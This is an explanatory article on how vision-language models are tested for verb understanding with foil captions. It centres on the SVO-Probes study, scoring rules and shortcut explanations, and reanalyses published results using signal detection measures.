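# Verb understanding in vision-language models: tests with altered verbs and what they show about grounding

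## How a verb foil tests a model

Vision-language models relate images to text, either by scoring how well they match or by generating text about an image. Developers use them for image search, for captioning and for describing pictures to people who cannot see them. These tasks often depend on understanding a verb. Hendricks and Nematzadeh (2021), in *Probing Image-Language Transformers for Verb Understanding*, give the example of a search engine that has to distinguish "eating an apple" from "cutting an apple". To test this ability, researchers show models images with sentences in which only the action is wrong. The published results are hard to reconcile. Scores on SVO-Probes, Hendricks and Nematzadeh's dataset, range from near chance to about 90%, and even a model that scores high may not have used the verb.

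A photograph of a girl lying on grass can be paired with two captions, "A girl lies on grass" and "A girl sits on grass". It forms a positive pair with the first caption, which matches it, and a negative pair with the second, which doesn't. The second caption is a foil, meaning that it differs from a correct caption in one controlled respect so that it no longer fits the image. It is a verb foil because only the action should differ. An image can also be a foil if the caption stays fixed and the picture changes.

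Suppose a model detects only the girl and the grass. Both captions mention a girl and grass, so the model can only guess between them. To do better from the picture, it needs evidence that separates lying from sitting, such as the angle of the girl's back. Verb grounding means using such evidence, and not only nouns, scenery or word statistics, to decide whether a verb applies. The argument for the test is that both captions have the same nouns, so a model that answers correctly must have used the verb and the picture together.

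That argument has a gap. A model could give "A girl sits on grass" a lower score just because the sentence is less common in its training text, regardless of the photograph. Most work in this field consists of finding such gaps and trying to close them.

### How a model arrives at "match"

A dual encoder, such as CLIP, has one network for images and another for text. Each network turns its input into a vector (a list of numbers), and the match score is the cosine of the angle between the image vector $u$ and the text vector $v$:

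$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

CLIP's developers trained it on 400 million image-text pairs to give high scores to real pairs and low scores to mismatched ones. CLIP processes the image and the caption separately, then scores the pair by cosine similarity. No fixed score separates a match from a mismatch, so a tester can see which of two captions scores higher but must choose a cut-off to judge whether a single caption is true.

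In a fusion encoder, image and text features interact before the model scores the match. ALBEF, for example, encodes the image and the caption separately, then combines them through cross-attention, which lets each word's representation draw on particular parts of the image. ViLBERT works similarly, but its image representations also draw on the text. A small classifier called the matching head then uses the combined features to produce a score between 0 and 1. Developers train it on image-text matching, the task of deciding whether a caption describes an image, and usually treat scores above 0.5 as a match.

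A generative model is a language model with image input, such as Flamingo or BLIP-2. The tester can ask it a yes-or-no question, such as "Is the girl sitting on the grass?" This is closest to how people use such systems, but the wording of the question can also affect the result.

### FOIL and the designs that followed

The word "foil" in this sense comes from *FOIL it! Find One mismatch between Image and Language caption*, in which Shekhar, Pezzelle and colleagues (2017) changed exactly one noun in a true caption. Earlier researchers had also set decoy captions against true ones, but the decoys often differed in several ways at once. One replaced "two elephants" on grass with "a herd of giraffes" on dirt, so a model could reject it by detecting any one of three differences.

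"FOIL it!" (Shekhar et al., 2017) altered nouns in captions from MSCOCO, a collection of photographs with at least five human-written captions each. It paired nouns from the same broad category, such as "bicycle" with "motorcycle" or "bird" with "dog", and used different pairs for training and testing so that a model could not memorise the swaps. It replaced a noun only if more than one caption of the photograph mentioned it, and only with an object absent from the photograph's annotations. For each image it kept the foil to which an existing captioning model gave the highest probability, since this was expected to be the hardest to spot. The result was 297,268 sets of image, caption and foil. A model had to classify captions as correct or foil, then find the wrong word, then supply the right one.

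On the classification task, the best model reached 64.1%, against 92.9% for the majority vote of three human judges. A "blind" model that saw only the caption got 55.6%, but it was too weak a check to reveal the language bias, which Shekhar and colleagues concluded was minimal. In *Defoiling Foiled Image Captions*, Madhyastha, Wang and Specia (2018) trained a simple classifier on only the set of words in each caption, and it reached 89.3%. The foil word weighed most in the classifier's decision in nearly 97% of cases.

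The same Trento group soon extended the method to other parts of speech. In *Vision and Language Integration*, Shekhar, Pezzelle and colleagues changed a caption so that a girl trying to "push" a skateboard was trying to "pull" it instead. They dropped the filters that had protected the noun data because the filters would have left too few verb examples. Without them, a blind model scored 77.9% on verbs, against 81.8% for the best model with access to the image.

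Later tests vary what changes and what the model must do. Applied to the girl on the grass, the main designs look like this:

| Design | What the model receives | Correct response | What else could produce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the image | "A girl lies on grass", with a photograph of a girl lying and one of a girl sitting | Match the first photograph only | Any other difference between the photographs |
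| Change the caption | One photograph, with "lies" and "sits" captions | Match the "lies" caption only | One sentence being likelier as text |
| Change both | Two photographs and two captions | Match each caption to its own photograph | Objects or scenery that go with one verb |
| Hide the verb | One photograph and "A girl ___ on grass" | Fill in "lies" | The verb that usually fits those nouns |
| Ask a question | One photograph and "Is the girl sitting?" | "No" | A habit of answering "no" |

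The first two designs have opposite weaknesses. With a fixed caption, a model cannot use word statistics to tell the two pairs apart, but the two photographs always differ in more than the verb. With a fixed photograph, there are no visual differences, but word statistics alone may favor the correct caption. Changing both the caption and the photograph partly addresses each weakness. A model that always scores one caption higher will get one photograph right and the other wrong, and a model that always prefers one photograph will get only one caption right. Winoground, one of the datasets that Bugliarello, Sartran and colleagues (2023) used in *Measuring Progress in Fine-grained Vision-and-Language Understanding*, has this form, with two captions that contain the same words in a different order.

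### Two ways to score the same answers

Write $s$ for a model's match score, on a scale from 0 to 1. Binary matching accuracy judges each pair alone. The model labels a pair "match" if $s$ is at least 0.5 and "no match" if it is lower. If there are $P$ positive and $N$ negative pairs, and the model labels $p$ and $n$ of them correctly, then

$$A_{\text{binary}}=\frac{p+n}{P+N}$$

Random guessing gives about 50% accuracy. A constant answer gives 50% only if positive and negative pairs are equally common. SVO-Probes has about 12,000 positive and 36,000 negative pairs, so a model that always said "no match" would score 75%. Hendricks and Nematzadeh therefore average the accuracies on the two kinds of pair, $\tfrac{1}{2}(p/P+n/N)$, where $p$ and $n$ are the numbers of correct answers on the $P$ positive and $N$ negative pairs. Any constant answer then scores 50%.

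Pairwise ranking accuracy takes a positive pair together with its negative pair and asks only which scores higher. With $M$ such items, of which the model ranks $r$ correctly,

$$A_{\text{rank}}=\frac{r}{M}, \qquad \text{an item being correct when } s_{\text{positive}}>s_{\text{negative}}$$

Chance is again 50%. Ties need a rule, which matters for a model that ignores verbs because it should produce many ties. *VALSE* (Parcalabescu, Cafagna and colleagues, 2021), a set of foil tests for several linguistic phenomena, gives two versions of the formula, one that counts ties as correct and one that doesn't.

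Hendricks and Nematzadeh give an example in which ranking and binary accuracy produce different results. A model scores a positive pair 0.91 and the negative pair 0.90. The item counts as correct under ranking because the positive pair scores higher, but binary accuracy is only 50% because the model classifies both pairs as matches. If every item in a dataset came out like this, the model would have a perfect ranking score and binary accuracy no better than chance. If the two scores were swapped, the ranking score would drop to zero, while binary accuracy would stay at 50%.

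Hendricks and Nematzadeh chose the binary measure because a model that gives 0.90 to a false caption has made a mistake, and ranking hides it. This seems right for any use in which the system must accept or reject one caption at a time. But a 0.5 threshold conflates whether a model's scores respond to the verb with whether they fall on the correct side of the threshold. Ranking isolates the first. It also allows comparisons with models that have no matching head, which is why Bugliarello and colleagues used it when they ran newer models on SVO-Probes. A gap of 0.01 on one item means very little, but the same gap in the right direction on nine items out of ten is systematic, which raises the question of what it depends on.

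### Rival explanations of a score

Verb grounding is one candidate. Four others recur throughout this literature.

In the best-known shortcut, the noun shortcut, a model reaches the right answer from the objects or people present, without evidence of the action. Holding the nouns constant may not rule this out, because the same noun can describe different objects. In a web summary of their study, Hendricks and Nematzadeh (2022) illustrate a verb foil with the sentence "A player tries to catch the ball". The matching picture shows a player catching a football, and the other shows a player kicking a soccer ball. A model that linked "catch" with footballs could pass without any information about hands or feet. The problem persists in newer systems, and *InstrAct* (2026), a paper on instructional videos, still lists object appearance and background scenery among the well-known shortcuts in action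 understanding.

The same two pictures could also differ in the pitch, the clothing or the distance of the camera. These differences are a separate explanation because they need not involve any object that the caption names. If photographs of people lying down are usually taken on beaches and those of people sitting are usually taken in parks, the background alone will give some information about the verb.

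FOIL's altered nouns were a weak test because models could detect them from language statistics. Parcalabescu and colleagues distinguish two forms of this problem. Some words may appear mostly in foils, which a trained classifier can learn, and some foils may describe unlikely events, which a language model can detect without any training on the test. A text-only baseline, the score a language model gets on the same items without the image, is therefore useful. Recent video models also rely on language. *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models* (2026) includes a condition with a blank video, where the right response is to abstain. Accuracy collapsed for every model except GPT-5-nano because the others still answered with the procedure's usual order of steps.

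Acceptance bias is a tendency to answer "match" or "yes" whether or not the caption is true. The best model in the original FOIL study accepted 91.9% of correct captions but caught only 36.4% of the foils. When Hendricks and Nematzadeh ran a ViLBERT-like model on FOIL without training it for the task, the figures were 99.0% and 11.8%. The average, 55.4%, could come from a model that doesn't know the nouns, but it could equally come from one that scores true captions higher than false ones but scores both too high. Generative models can show this bias in conversation. In *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models*, users made false claims that swapped one fine-grained action for another. People rejected 80.0% of these claims and Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected 77.1%, but Qwen3-VL-235B rejected only 39.8%, where random answers would have given 50%.

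Scores can therefore overstate or understate grounding. Nouns, scenery and word statistics can raise a score without any grounding, and acceptance bias can keep binary accuracy near 50% even when a model has some grounding.

### Why verbs may be harder than nouns

Psychologists have long debated why children in most languages learn nouns before verbs, and parts of that debate also apply to vision-language models. Gentner (2006), in *Why Verbs Are Hard to Learn*, argues that concrete nouns name things that perception has already separated from their surroundings. A verb expresses only some of the relations among those things, and languages differ in which ones their verbs express. English verbs tend to express the manner of motion (the bottle "floated" into the cave), whereas Spanish verbs tend to express the direction (it "entered" the cave, floating).

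Gentner (2016), in *Language as cognitive tool kit*, reviews two suggestive experiments with children. In one, two-year-olds learned new nouns much faster than new verbs, but they learned to imitate new actions faster than either, so difficulty perceiving the actions does not explain the slower verb learning. In the other, Mandarin-speaking children aged three to five who heard a new verb for a scene tended to attach it to the object, which closely resembles a noun shortcut. Some researchers disputed the noun advantage for Korean and Mandarin, but Gentner judges that later evidence has largely supported it.

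A rival account attributes the difficulty to the input. As Snedeker, Gleitman and Brent (1999) summarise it, the scene in which a child hears a word gives far more information about a noun's meaning than about a verb's. This account may be more relevant to vision-language models, which learn from scenes paired with sentences.

Zhou, Tarr and Yurovsky (2025), in *Quantifying the roles of visual, linguistic, and visual-linguistic complexity*, compared how nouns and verbs look in photographs. They took 210 nouns and 210 verbs from a set of annotated photographs and ran the relevant image regions through a neural network. Pictures of the same verb varied more than pictures of the same noun, and different verbs were harder to tell apart. They also tested whether words with similar uses in text have similar-looking pictures. With one example per word, the true pairing of words and pictures beat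 75.6% of random pairings for nouns but only 59.8% for verbs. With about eight pictures per verb, and a stable representation of each word's use in text, verbs nearly caught up. This suggests that pictures of verbs do reflect how the verbs are used in text, but that it takes more examples to detect. The network was trained on ImageNet, a collection organised around objects, which may have favoured nouns.

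Another obstacle is that a single photograph doesn't show movement over time, so someone standing can look much like someone walking. Zhou and colleagues needed fewer examples per verb when they used video clips.

Several verbs usually fit the same scene. When one person chases another, the other flees. Parcalabescu and colleagues point out that a mother who scolds her son also talks to him, so "A mother talks to her son" is not a good foil for "A mother scolds her son", but "A mother encourages her son" is. They count a foil as valid only if it differs minimally from the caption, it does not describe the image, and independent judges agree that the caption fits and the foil does not. Of the 779 verb replacements they gave to human annotators, 648 passed.

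## One caption, two images: the SVO-Probes study of 2021

For SVO-Probes, Hendricks and Nematzadeh kept the caption fixed and changed the photograph, so word statistics, which revealed the altered nouns in FOIL, don't help a model. The drawback is that someone has to find a second photograph and check that the caption is false for it.

SVO stands for subject, verb and object. Each caption is based on a triplet such as ⟨girl, lie, grass⟩, and the second photograph matches a triplet with one word changed: ⟨puppy, lie, grass⟩ for a subject foil, ⟨girl, sit, grass⟩ for a verb foil, or ⟨girl, lie, beach⟩ for an object foil. Hendricks and Nematzadeh compared results across the three types of foil to test whether verbs are especially hard for models.

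### From web captions to checked pairs

Most models of this type had learned from Conceptual Captions, a set of about three million web images with the descriptive text that web pages attach to them. Hendricks and Nematzadeh drew their test words from the same captions, so that unfamiliar vocabulary could not explain a failure. They used verbs that occurred at least 50 times in the captions, along with verbs from imSitu, an earlier collection of photographs labelled with verbs that people had marked as reliably recognisable in pictures.

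A parser then extracted triplets from the captions. The object in a triplet need not be a direct object, as with "grass" in "lies on grass." Hendricks and Nematzadeh dropped triplets that contained pronouns or occurred fewer than five times. They kept a triplet only if another had the same subject and object but a different verb. This left 11,230 triplets and 421 verbs.

For each triplet they took five results from Google Image Search and removed any image whose address appeared in Conceptual Captions. Paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk then checked the material in three stages:

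| Stage | What the workers did | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Check the image | Three workers judged whether the subject, verb and object were all visible; two had to agree | 58% of images |
| Write the caption | A worker wrote a sentence with all three words and no extra information, or declined | 86% of images |
| Check the foil | Three workers saw the caption with both photographs and chose which it fitted: one, the other, both or neither; two had to agree | 68% of pairs |

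The last stage deals with scenes that several verbs can fit. A search for "girl sit grass" may return a girl half lying down, and the workers could answer that the caption fits both pictures. About a third of the candidate pairs failed this check. Some bad pairs probably passed, since two votes out of three were enough. Beňová, Košecká and colleagues, who re-examined SVO-Probes in *Beyond Image-Text Matching* (2024), warn that foil datasets in general contain negative pairs that are not actually negative.

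The dataset has about 14,000 images and 48,000 image-caption pairs, with 100 different subjects and 275 objects. Roughly 23,000 of the pairs are verb foils, 8,000 are object foils and 5,000 are subject foils. No earlier dataset combined so many verbs with controlled foils. HICO, a collection of human-object interactions, had 117 verbs, and imSitu had 504 but no captions or foils. The subjects are much less varied than the verbs. *Scalable Performance Analysis for Vision-Language Models* (Castro, Ignat and Mihalcea, 2023) notes that "person", "man" and "woman" are far more frequent than other words.

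The dataset has also shrunk, because researchers have to download the photographs from their original web addresses and many of those no longer work. *DisCoCLIP* (2025) obtained 8,984 of 14,097 images on 2 May 2025. It also used a language model to correct the grammar and spelling of the captions, one of which reads "A animal lays in the grass." SVO-Probes scores from different years may therefore be based on rather different sets of items.

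### Seven variants of one model

The main model in the study was a close copy of ViLBERT, the fusion encoder described earlier. A companion study, *Decoupling the Role of Data, Attention, and Losses in Multimodal Transformers* (Hendricks, Mellor and colleagues, 2021), describes how it was built and trained. An object detector picks out regions of the photograph, and the model receives a list of numbers for each region. The detector had learned to predict objects and their attributes, such as colour, but not actions, so any evidence for a verb has to come through features made for recognising objects.

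The model was trained to fill in hidden words, predict what kind of object a hidden image region contained, and decide whether a caption and an image matched. For the matching task, the mismatched captions came from other images in the same training batch. A picture of a beach might appear with a sentence about a kitchen, which a model can reject from the nouns alone. The model would rarely have seen a caption with the right people and place but the wrong action, so the task did little to train it to reject such captions.

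The variants change either one of these tasks or the attention between text and image. Attention updates the representation of a word or an image region by mixing in information from other words or regions. In the main model, information passes in both directions between words and regions. The table gives the average accuracy for each variant (chance is 50%).

| Variant | What differs from the main model | Subjects | Verbs | Objects | Overall |
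|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main model | – | 67.0 | 60.8 | 73.4 | 64.3 |
| Merged attention | Words and regions each draw on both words and regions | 69.1 | 60.7 | 74.1 | 64.7 |
| Text queries only | Words draw on regions, but not the reverse | 71.5 | 64.5 | 77.7 | 68.1 |
| Image queries only | Regions draw on words, but not the reverse | 68.2 | 59.7 | 75.6 | 64.3 |
| Separate | No attention between text and image | 52.6 | 51.8 | 53.9 | 52.4 |
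| No region task | Training without hidden image regions | 73.5 | 65.5 | 80.1 | 69.5 |
| No word task | Training without hidden words | 64.8 | 57.4 | 69.5 | 60.8 |

Accuracy is lowest for verbs and highest for objects in every row. The separate variant is barely above chance, but the verb scores of the others fall within about eight points of each other. Hendricks and Nematzadeh also tried a simpler baseline, which converts the caption into one vector with the language model BERT and the detector's output into another, then multiplies the two element by element. It has no attention between text and image, yet it scored 66.3% overall, two points above the main model, and it was also weakest on verbs.

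These results are for models from 2021, trained on at most a few million images. Later models did far better on the same dataset, partly because researchers scored them by ranking.

### A strong tendency to accept

The main model's 60.8% on verbs is an average of two very different figures. It labelled 93.8% of the true pairs correctly but only 27.8% of the verb foils, so it accepted the caption for 72% of the photographs that showed the wrong action. This large acceptance bias makes the variants hard to compare, because a variant can raise its average just by predicting "match" less often.

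Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to analyse yes-or-no judgements, offers a way to separate the two effects. Let $H$ be the share of true pairs that a model accepts and $F$ the share of foils that it accepts. Then

$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

where $z$ converts a share into the matching point on a standard normal curve. A model that can't tell true pairs from foils has a $d'$ of zero, however often it says "match". For the main model on verbs, $H$ is 0.938 and $F$ is 0.722, which gives $1.54-0.59=0.95$. The formula assumes that the scores of true pairs and foils form two bell curves of equal width, possibly after rescaling. The published percentages can't confirm that, so the values are approximate.

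The next table applies the formula to Hendricks and Nematzadeh's figures for verbs. The last column is from a different test, which they report for reference. It shows how often each variant ranked the right photograph first for a caption from Flickr30k, a set of captioned photographs.

| Variant | True pairs right | Verb foils right | $d'$ for verbs | Flickr retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merged attention | 94.4 | 27.0 | 0.98 | 40.0 |
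| Main model | 93.8 | 27.8 | 0.95 | 41.9 |
| No region task | 85.6 | 45.5 | 0.95 | 41.1 |
| Text queries only | 80.2 | 48.9 | 0.82 | 33.6 |
| Image queries only | 91.6 | 27.8 | 0.79 | 31.6 |
| No word task | 92.5 | 22.4 | 0.68 | 20.2 |
| Separate | 49.1 | 54.6 | 0.09 | 16.9 |

Hendricks and Nematzadeh were surprised that the text-queries variant did better than the main model on SVO-Probes, despite being clearly worse at retrieval. They suggest that the main model's stronger attention may have overfitted to its training images. They also conclude that the region task stops a model from learning fine-grained distinctions. Neither explanation seems necessary for the verb results, because the better-scoring variants differed mostly in having a stricter standard for a match. By $d'$, dropping the region task makes no difference to verbs, the text-queries variant is worse than the main model,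 and the variants rank almost as they do on retrieval. The simple baseline also loses its lead, with an overall $d'$ of about 0.87 against 1.15 for the main model.

A $d'$ of 0.95 is modest but well above zero. Under the same assumption, a randomly chosen true pair would score higher than a randomly chosen verb foil about 75% of the time. The main model's scores responded to some difference between the photographs, even though its yes-or-no answers were close to useless for rejecting a wrong verb.

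### Frequency and similarity

A general tendency to accept pairs can't explain why accuracy was lowest for verbs. The main model accepted nearly the same share of true pairs in each role (94.4% for subjects and objects, 93.8% for verbs), but it rejected 39.5% of subject foils, 52.4% of object foils and 27.8% of verb foils. Hendricks and Nematzadeh checked whether some other property of the items caused the difference.

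The rarity of triplets in the training data does not explain why verb foils were harder than subject and object foils. The researchers sorted triplets by how often they occurred in Conceptual Captions: fewer than 10 times, 10 to 200 times, or more than 200 times. Verb foils were the hardest in all three groups, followed by subject foils and then object foils. The order was the same whether the researchers sorted by the caption's triplet or by the triplet of the wrong photograph.

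The similarity between the original word and its replacement could also explain why some foils were harder than others. "Child" is closer in meaning to "adult" than to "dog", so a foil that replaces a child with an adult should be harder to detect. Hendricks and Nematzadeh measured this similarity with word2vec, which represents words as vectors based on the words that appear near them in text. The average similarity was 0.49 for subjects, 0.29 for verbs and 0.27 for objects. This helps explain why subjects were harder than objects, but not why verbs were harder than both, since verbs and objects have nearly equal values. Across individual items, similarity also correlated less strongly with the model's score for verb foils (0.145) than for subject foils (0.264) or object foils (0.277).

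This control is weaker than it looks, because word2vec measures how similarly words are used, not how similar their pictures look. "Sit" and "lie" could be as far apart in text as "grass" and "beach" while their photographs look much more alike. Zhou and colleagues found that pictures of different verbs are harder to tell apart than pictures of different nouns, which suggests that this happens often. A fair comparison would match the verb and noun foils on visual similarity, which nobody did in 2021.

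Grammatical role also had an effect apart from the choice of noun, though the foils used in each role may explain it. For 21 nouns that appeared both as subjects and as objects, the main model caught 42.9% of the foils in subject position and 56.4% in object position.

For the last of these checks, Hendricks and Nematzadeh found the ten nearest neighbours of each SVO-Probes image among a million Conceptual Captions images. They then compared the scores of false pairs whose images were more like the training data with the scores of those whose images were less like it. The average score differed by 0.083 for the main model and by 0.024 for the text-queries variant. This is their evidence for overfitting, but it bears on the difference between the variants, not the difference between verbs and nouns.

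### Training on cleaner captions

Conceptual Captions is noisy. Its captions often mention things the picture doesn't show, and sometimes don't describe the picture at all. Hendricks and colleagues measured how many words in a caption also appeared among the detector's labels for the image. The average was 0.11 for Conceptual Captions and 0.42 for MSCOCO's human-written captions. A model trained on the noisier set might learn to accept loosely related captions, such as verb foils, as matches.

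To test this idea, Hendricks and Nematzadeh trained the main model again on MSCOCO, which has only 83,000 training images where their copy of Conceptual Captions had 2.7 million. The share of foils it caught went up for every role, and it doubled for verbs:

| Training data | True pairs | Subject foils | Verb foils | Object foils | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual Captions | 93.8 | 39.5 | 27.8 | 52.4 | 64.3 |
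| MSCOCO | 75.2 | 66.0 | 55.5 | 73.4 | 68.0 |

They concluded that less noisy data is better for learning fine-grained differences, even though MSCOCO is smaller and has a different vocabulary. But accuracy on true pairs fell by almost 19 points. Calculated with the overall accuracy on true pairs, $d'$ for verbs is about 0.82 after training on MSCOCO, slightly below the 0.95 for Conceptual Captions. So the cleaner data removed much of the acceptance bias without clearly improving the model's ability to tell a right action from a wrong one. Less familiar material could also explain the reduced bias, because SVO-Probes takes its vocabulary from Conceptual Captions and a model trained on MSCOCO may therefore give lower scores to everything.

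FOIL offers a contrast because its captions and photographs come from MSCOCO. On this test, the model trained on MSCOCO caught 49.0% of the noun foils, up from 11.8%, and still accepted 95.0% of the true captions, down from 99.0%. Training can therefore make a model better at telling correct nouns from wrong ones, but because the training and test data matched here, the cleaner captions may not explain the gain.

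### The easiest and hardest verbs

To compare individual verbs, Hendricks and Nematzadeh used only triplets with at least 30 false images, which left 147 verbs. They ranked these verbs by the share of false images that the main model correctly rejected.

| Easiest | Hardest |
|---|---|
| tackle, reach, arrive, pitch, accept, congratulate, lead, present, celebrate, attend | argue, beat, break, burn, buy, cast, comb, crash, cut, decorate |

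"Cut", "argue" and "break" were among the 20 hardest verbs for all the variants, and "direct", "battle", "surround", "skate" and "participate" were among the 20 easiest. Neither list has an obvious theme. "Tackle" and "pitch" belong to sports with distinctive clothes and fields, which could make a wrong photograph easy to reject without any evidence of the action, but "lead" and "reach" occur in many settings. The hardest verbs in the table are in alphabetical order and stop at "d", which would be an odd coincidence if they were the ten lowest scores out of 147. Perhaps many verbs tied at the bottom and the table shows the first ten alphabetically.

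Verbs that appear in imSitu were harder for the main model than the rest, even though annotators had judged them to be visible in photographs, which should have made them easier. Hendricks and Nematzadeh had no explanation, though they noted that imSitu is an imperfect guide because it lacks some clearly visual verbs, such as "swim". One possibility is that the other verbs, which were chosen because they were common in captions, include many like "attend" and "celebrate" that describe an occasion more than a movement. A wrong photograph for "attend" may show a different kind of event, which is easier to notice than a different position of the hands. The published lists are consistent with this guess but can't confirm it.

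How hard a verb is can depend on the model, so the lists shouldn't be read as facts about the verbs themselves. Castro and colleagues looked for features of SVO-Probes items that were associated with a larger or smaller gap between CLIP's scores for the right and wrong photographs. Grooming verbs such as "wash", "brush" and "shave" were associated with a larger gap, which means they were relatively easy for CLIP. But "comb", also a grooming verb, was one of the hardest for the 2021 model.

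### Are verbs really harder than nouns?

In SVO-Probes, verbs are harder than subjects and objects for all seven variants, for the simple baseline, for both training sets and at every level of frequency. Two years later, Castro and colleagues found the same pattern for CLIP under pairwise ranking, with scores of 81.5% for verbs, 86.9% for subjects and 88.8% for objects.

The FOIL results complicate this. The main model caught 27.8% of verb foils on SVO-Probes but only 11.8% of FOIL's noun foils, so by this measure the nouns were harder. It also accepted nearly every true caption in FOIL. $d'$ takes this into account and is about 1.14 for FOIL's nouns, slightly above the 0.95 for SVO-Probes' verbs but well below the 1.65 for SVO-Probes' objects. The comparison is rough because the tests use different captions, and FOIL changes the caption while SVO-Probes changes the image. Still, the choice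 of foils is a likely reason the model did much worse on FOIL's nouns than on SVO-Probes' objects. Shekhar and colleagues chose theirs to be hard to spot, whereas Hendricks and Nematzadeh accepted any object that made another triplet from their list.

Shekhar and colleagues' own analysis supports this. The closer the foil was to the original word in word2vec, the more often their models missed it. One model caught every foil that replaced "racket" with "glove" but only 0.4% of those that replaced "zebra" with "giraffe". Closeness wasn't the only factor. The same model also missed every swap of "motorcycle" for "airplane", and common words were harder than rare ones. Still, detection rates within nouns ranged from 0% to 100%, a far larger difference than the 25 points between verb foils and object foils on SVO-Probes.

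Verbs came out easier in one case. The best model of 2017 caught 36.4% of FOIL's noun foils, but Madhyastha and colleagues report that it caught 57.9% of the verb foils that the Trento group made later. The group built the two sets differently, so this doesn't show that verbs are easier in general. Verbs were harder than nouns for models on the foils in SVO-Probes, but showing that verbs are harder in general would require noun and verb foils of equal difficulty by some independent standard, which SVO-Probes doesn't have.

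### Two photographs differ in more than the verb

Hendricks and Nematzadeh describe their negative examples as differing from the positive image only in the subject, verb or object. This is true of the triplets, but the photographs also differ in other ways. Workers confirmed that each photograph showed the three words in its triplet, but nothing controlled the rest of the picture. One published verb foil pairs the caption "A man jumping into a river" with a photograph for ⟨man, kayak, river⟩. A photograph of kayaking contains a kayak, and probably a paddle, so a model could reject the caption because of the boat, without recognizing what the man is doing.

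Awal, Ahmadi and colleagues (2024) raise this problem in *VisMin* for other tests that use pairs of photographs, including Winoground. They argue that when objects, attributes and backgrounds all change together, the test becomes easier and no longer shows which aspect a model understands. They don't discuss SVO-Probes, but their argument applies to it too.

Beňová and colleagues tested LXMERT, another fusion encoder of the same generation, on an SVO-Probes photograph of a man walking on a trail, with the caption "The person ran on the trail." The model correctly rejected the caption, with a probability of 98.7%. They then used the model's attention to estimate how much each word contributed to the answer. "Person" and "trail" contributed most, although both words matched the photograph. For another photograph, with the caption "A woman lies on a beach", the model was right again, and "lies"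 contributed most. The examples show that a correct rejection need not depend on the verb, but two examples can't establish how common each case is, and relevance maps like these are only an approximate guide to what a model computes.

The objection casts much more doubt on high scores than on low ones. Extra differences between the photographs give a model more ways to answer correctly, so they can't easily explain why the main model accepted 72% of the verb foils. But they could explain a good part of its $d'$ of 0.95, and they matter more for later models with scores of 80% or 90%.

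A better test would keep the same person in the same place and change only the action, which is difficult to do with photographs. *Equivariant Similarity for Vision-Language Foundation Models* (2023) points out that a minimal change is easy to define for a sentence, for example by reordering its words, but hard to define for an image, because pixels are continuous and entangled. Its dataset, EqBen, takes pairs of similar images from videos and computer-generated scenes. Awal and colleagues instead edited images with generative models. Only 26% of the edited images passed the first human check, and the rest failed mostly because they looked unnatural. The edits cover objects, attributes, counts and positions, but not actions.

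## SVO-Probes from 2022 to 2026: new models and new scoring rules

Overall matching scores published for SVO-Probes since 2021 range from about 45% to just over 92%. Better models explain part of that range, but researchers also changed the scoring rule, averaged their results in different ways and tested on different surviving parts of the dataset. One group of very low scores also looks like a mistake.

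### Ranking two photographs

Bugliarello and colleagues used pairwise ranking, which doesn't require a matching head. By November 2022, they could obtain only 30,578 of the dataset's roughly 48,000 pairs. The table shows the results for some of their models (chance is 50%).

| Model | Subjects | Verbs | Objects | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 83.6 | 79.0 | 88.1 | 81.6 |
| BLIP-2 | 87.6 | 84.6 | 91.7 | 86.5 |
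| ALBEF, 4 million images | 88.5 | 85.4 | 93.7 | 87.6 |
| ALBEF, 14 million images | 89.4 | 86.4 | 94.7 | 88.6 |
| Flamingo | 90.1 | 86.7 | 92.3 | 88.4 |
| X-VLM, 4 million images | 89.3 | 87.1 | 94.5 | 88.9 |
| X-VLM, 16 million images | 90.3 | 88.4 | 94.6 | 90.0 |
| BLIP, 14 million images | 49.8 | 48.8 | 47.5 | 48.7 |
| BLIP, 129 million images | 50.8 | 51.4 | 51.8 | 51.4 |

X-VLM is a fusion encoder that builds on ALBEF and also learns where objects are in a picture. It scored higher than Flamingo with 239 million parameters to Flamingo's 80 billion, so size alone doesn't determine the score. The overall column counts every item equally, and nearly two thirds of the foils in SVO-Probes are verb foils, so each overall score is closer to the verb score than a plain average of the three roles would be.

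BLIP aside, verbs are the hardest role for every model, as they were in 2021. But the verb scores are far above the 60.8% of Hendricks and Nematzadeh's main model, and much of that jump comes from the new rule. If the scores of true pairs and foils form two bell curves of equal width, ranking accuracy follows directly from $d'$, the measure of separation used above for the 2021 results:

$$A_{\text{rank}}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

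Here $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $x$. The 2021 model's $d'$ of about 0.95 for verbs gives the 75% mentioned earlier. On this rough estimate, the change of scoring rule accounts for about 14 of the 18 percentage points separating that model from CLIP. X-VLM's 88.4% corresponds to a $d'$ of about 1.7, so the newer models also got better at telling right photographs from wrong ones.

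*MASS* (2025), a paper about language bias in image-text matching, uses the stricter scoring of Winoground. Each test item has two photographs with a caption for each, which gives four match scores. To pass the text score, each photograph must match its own caption better than the other one. To pass the image score, each caption must match its own photograph better than the other one. The group score requires both. Random match scores would pass the text score 25% of the time and the image score equally often. They would pass the group score one time in six, because only 4 of the 24 possible orderings of four numbers put both correct pairs above both wrong ones. The same percentage therefore means something different under these rules than under pairwise ranking.

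### BLIP's chance-level scores

In 2023, Bugliarello and colleagues tested four versions of BLIP, which all scored at chance in all three roles and no higher than 51.4% overall. Yet the version trained on 14 million images was good at retrieval. Given a caption from Flickr30K, it ranked the right photograph first among 1,000 in 78.4% of cases, ahead of ALBEF's 75.9%. Retrieval has the same form as SVO-Probes, with one caption and several photographs, so a model that can pick one photograph out of 1,000 should be able to tell a picture of a girl from a picture of a puppy.

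Their only explanation is that BLIP learned partly by generating captions word by word, whereas their tests depend on how well a model aligns images with text. This is hard to reconcile with BLIP-2's score of 86.5%, because BLIP-2 was trained with the same objectives on the same 129 million images.

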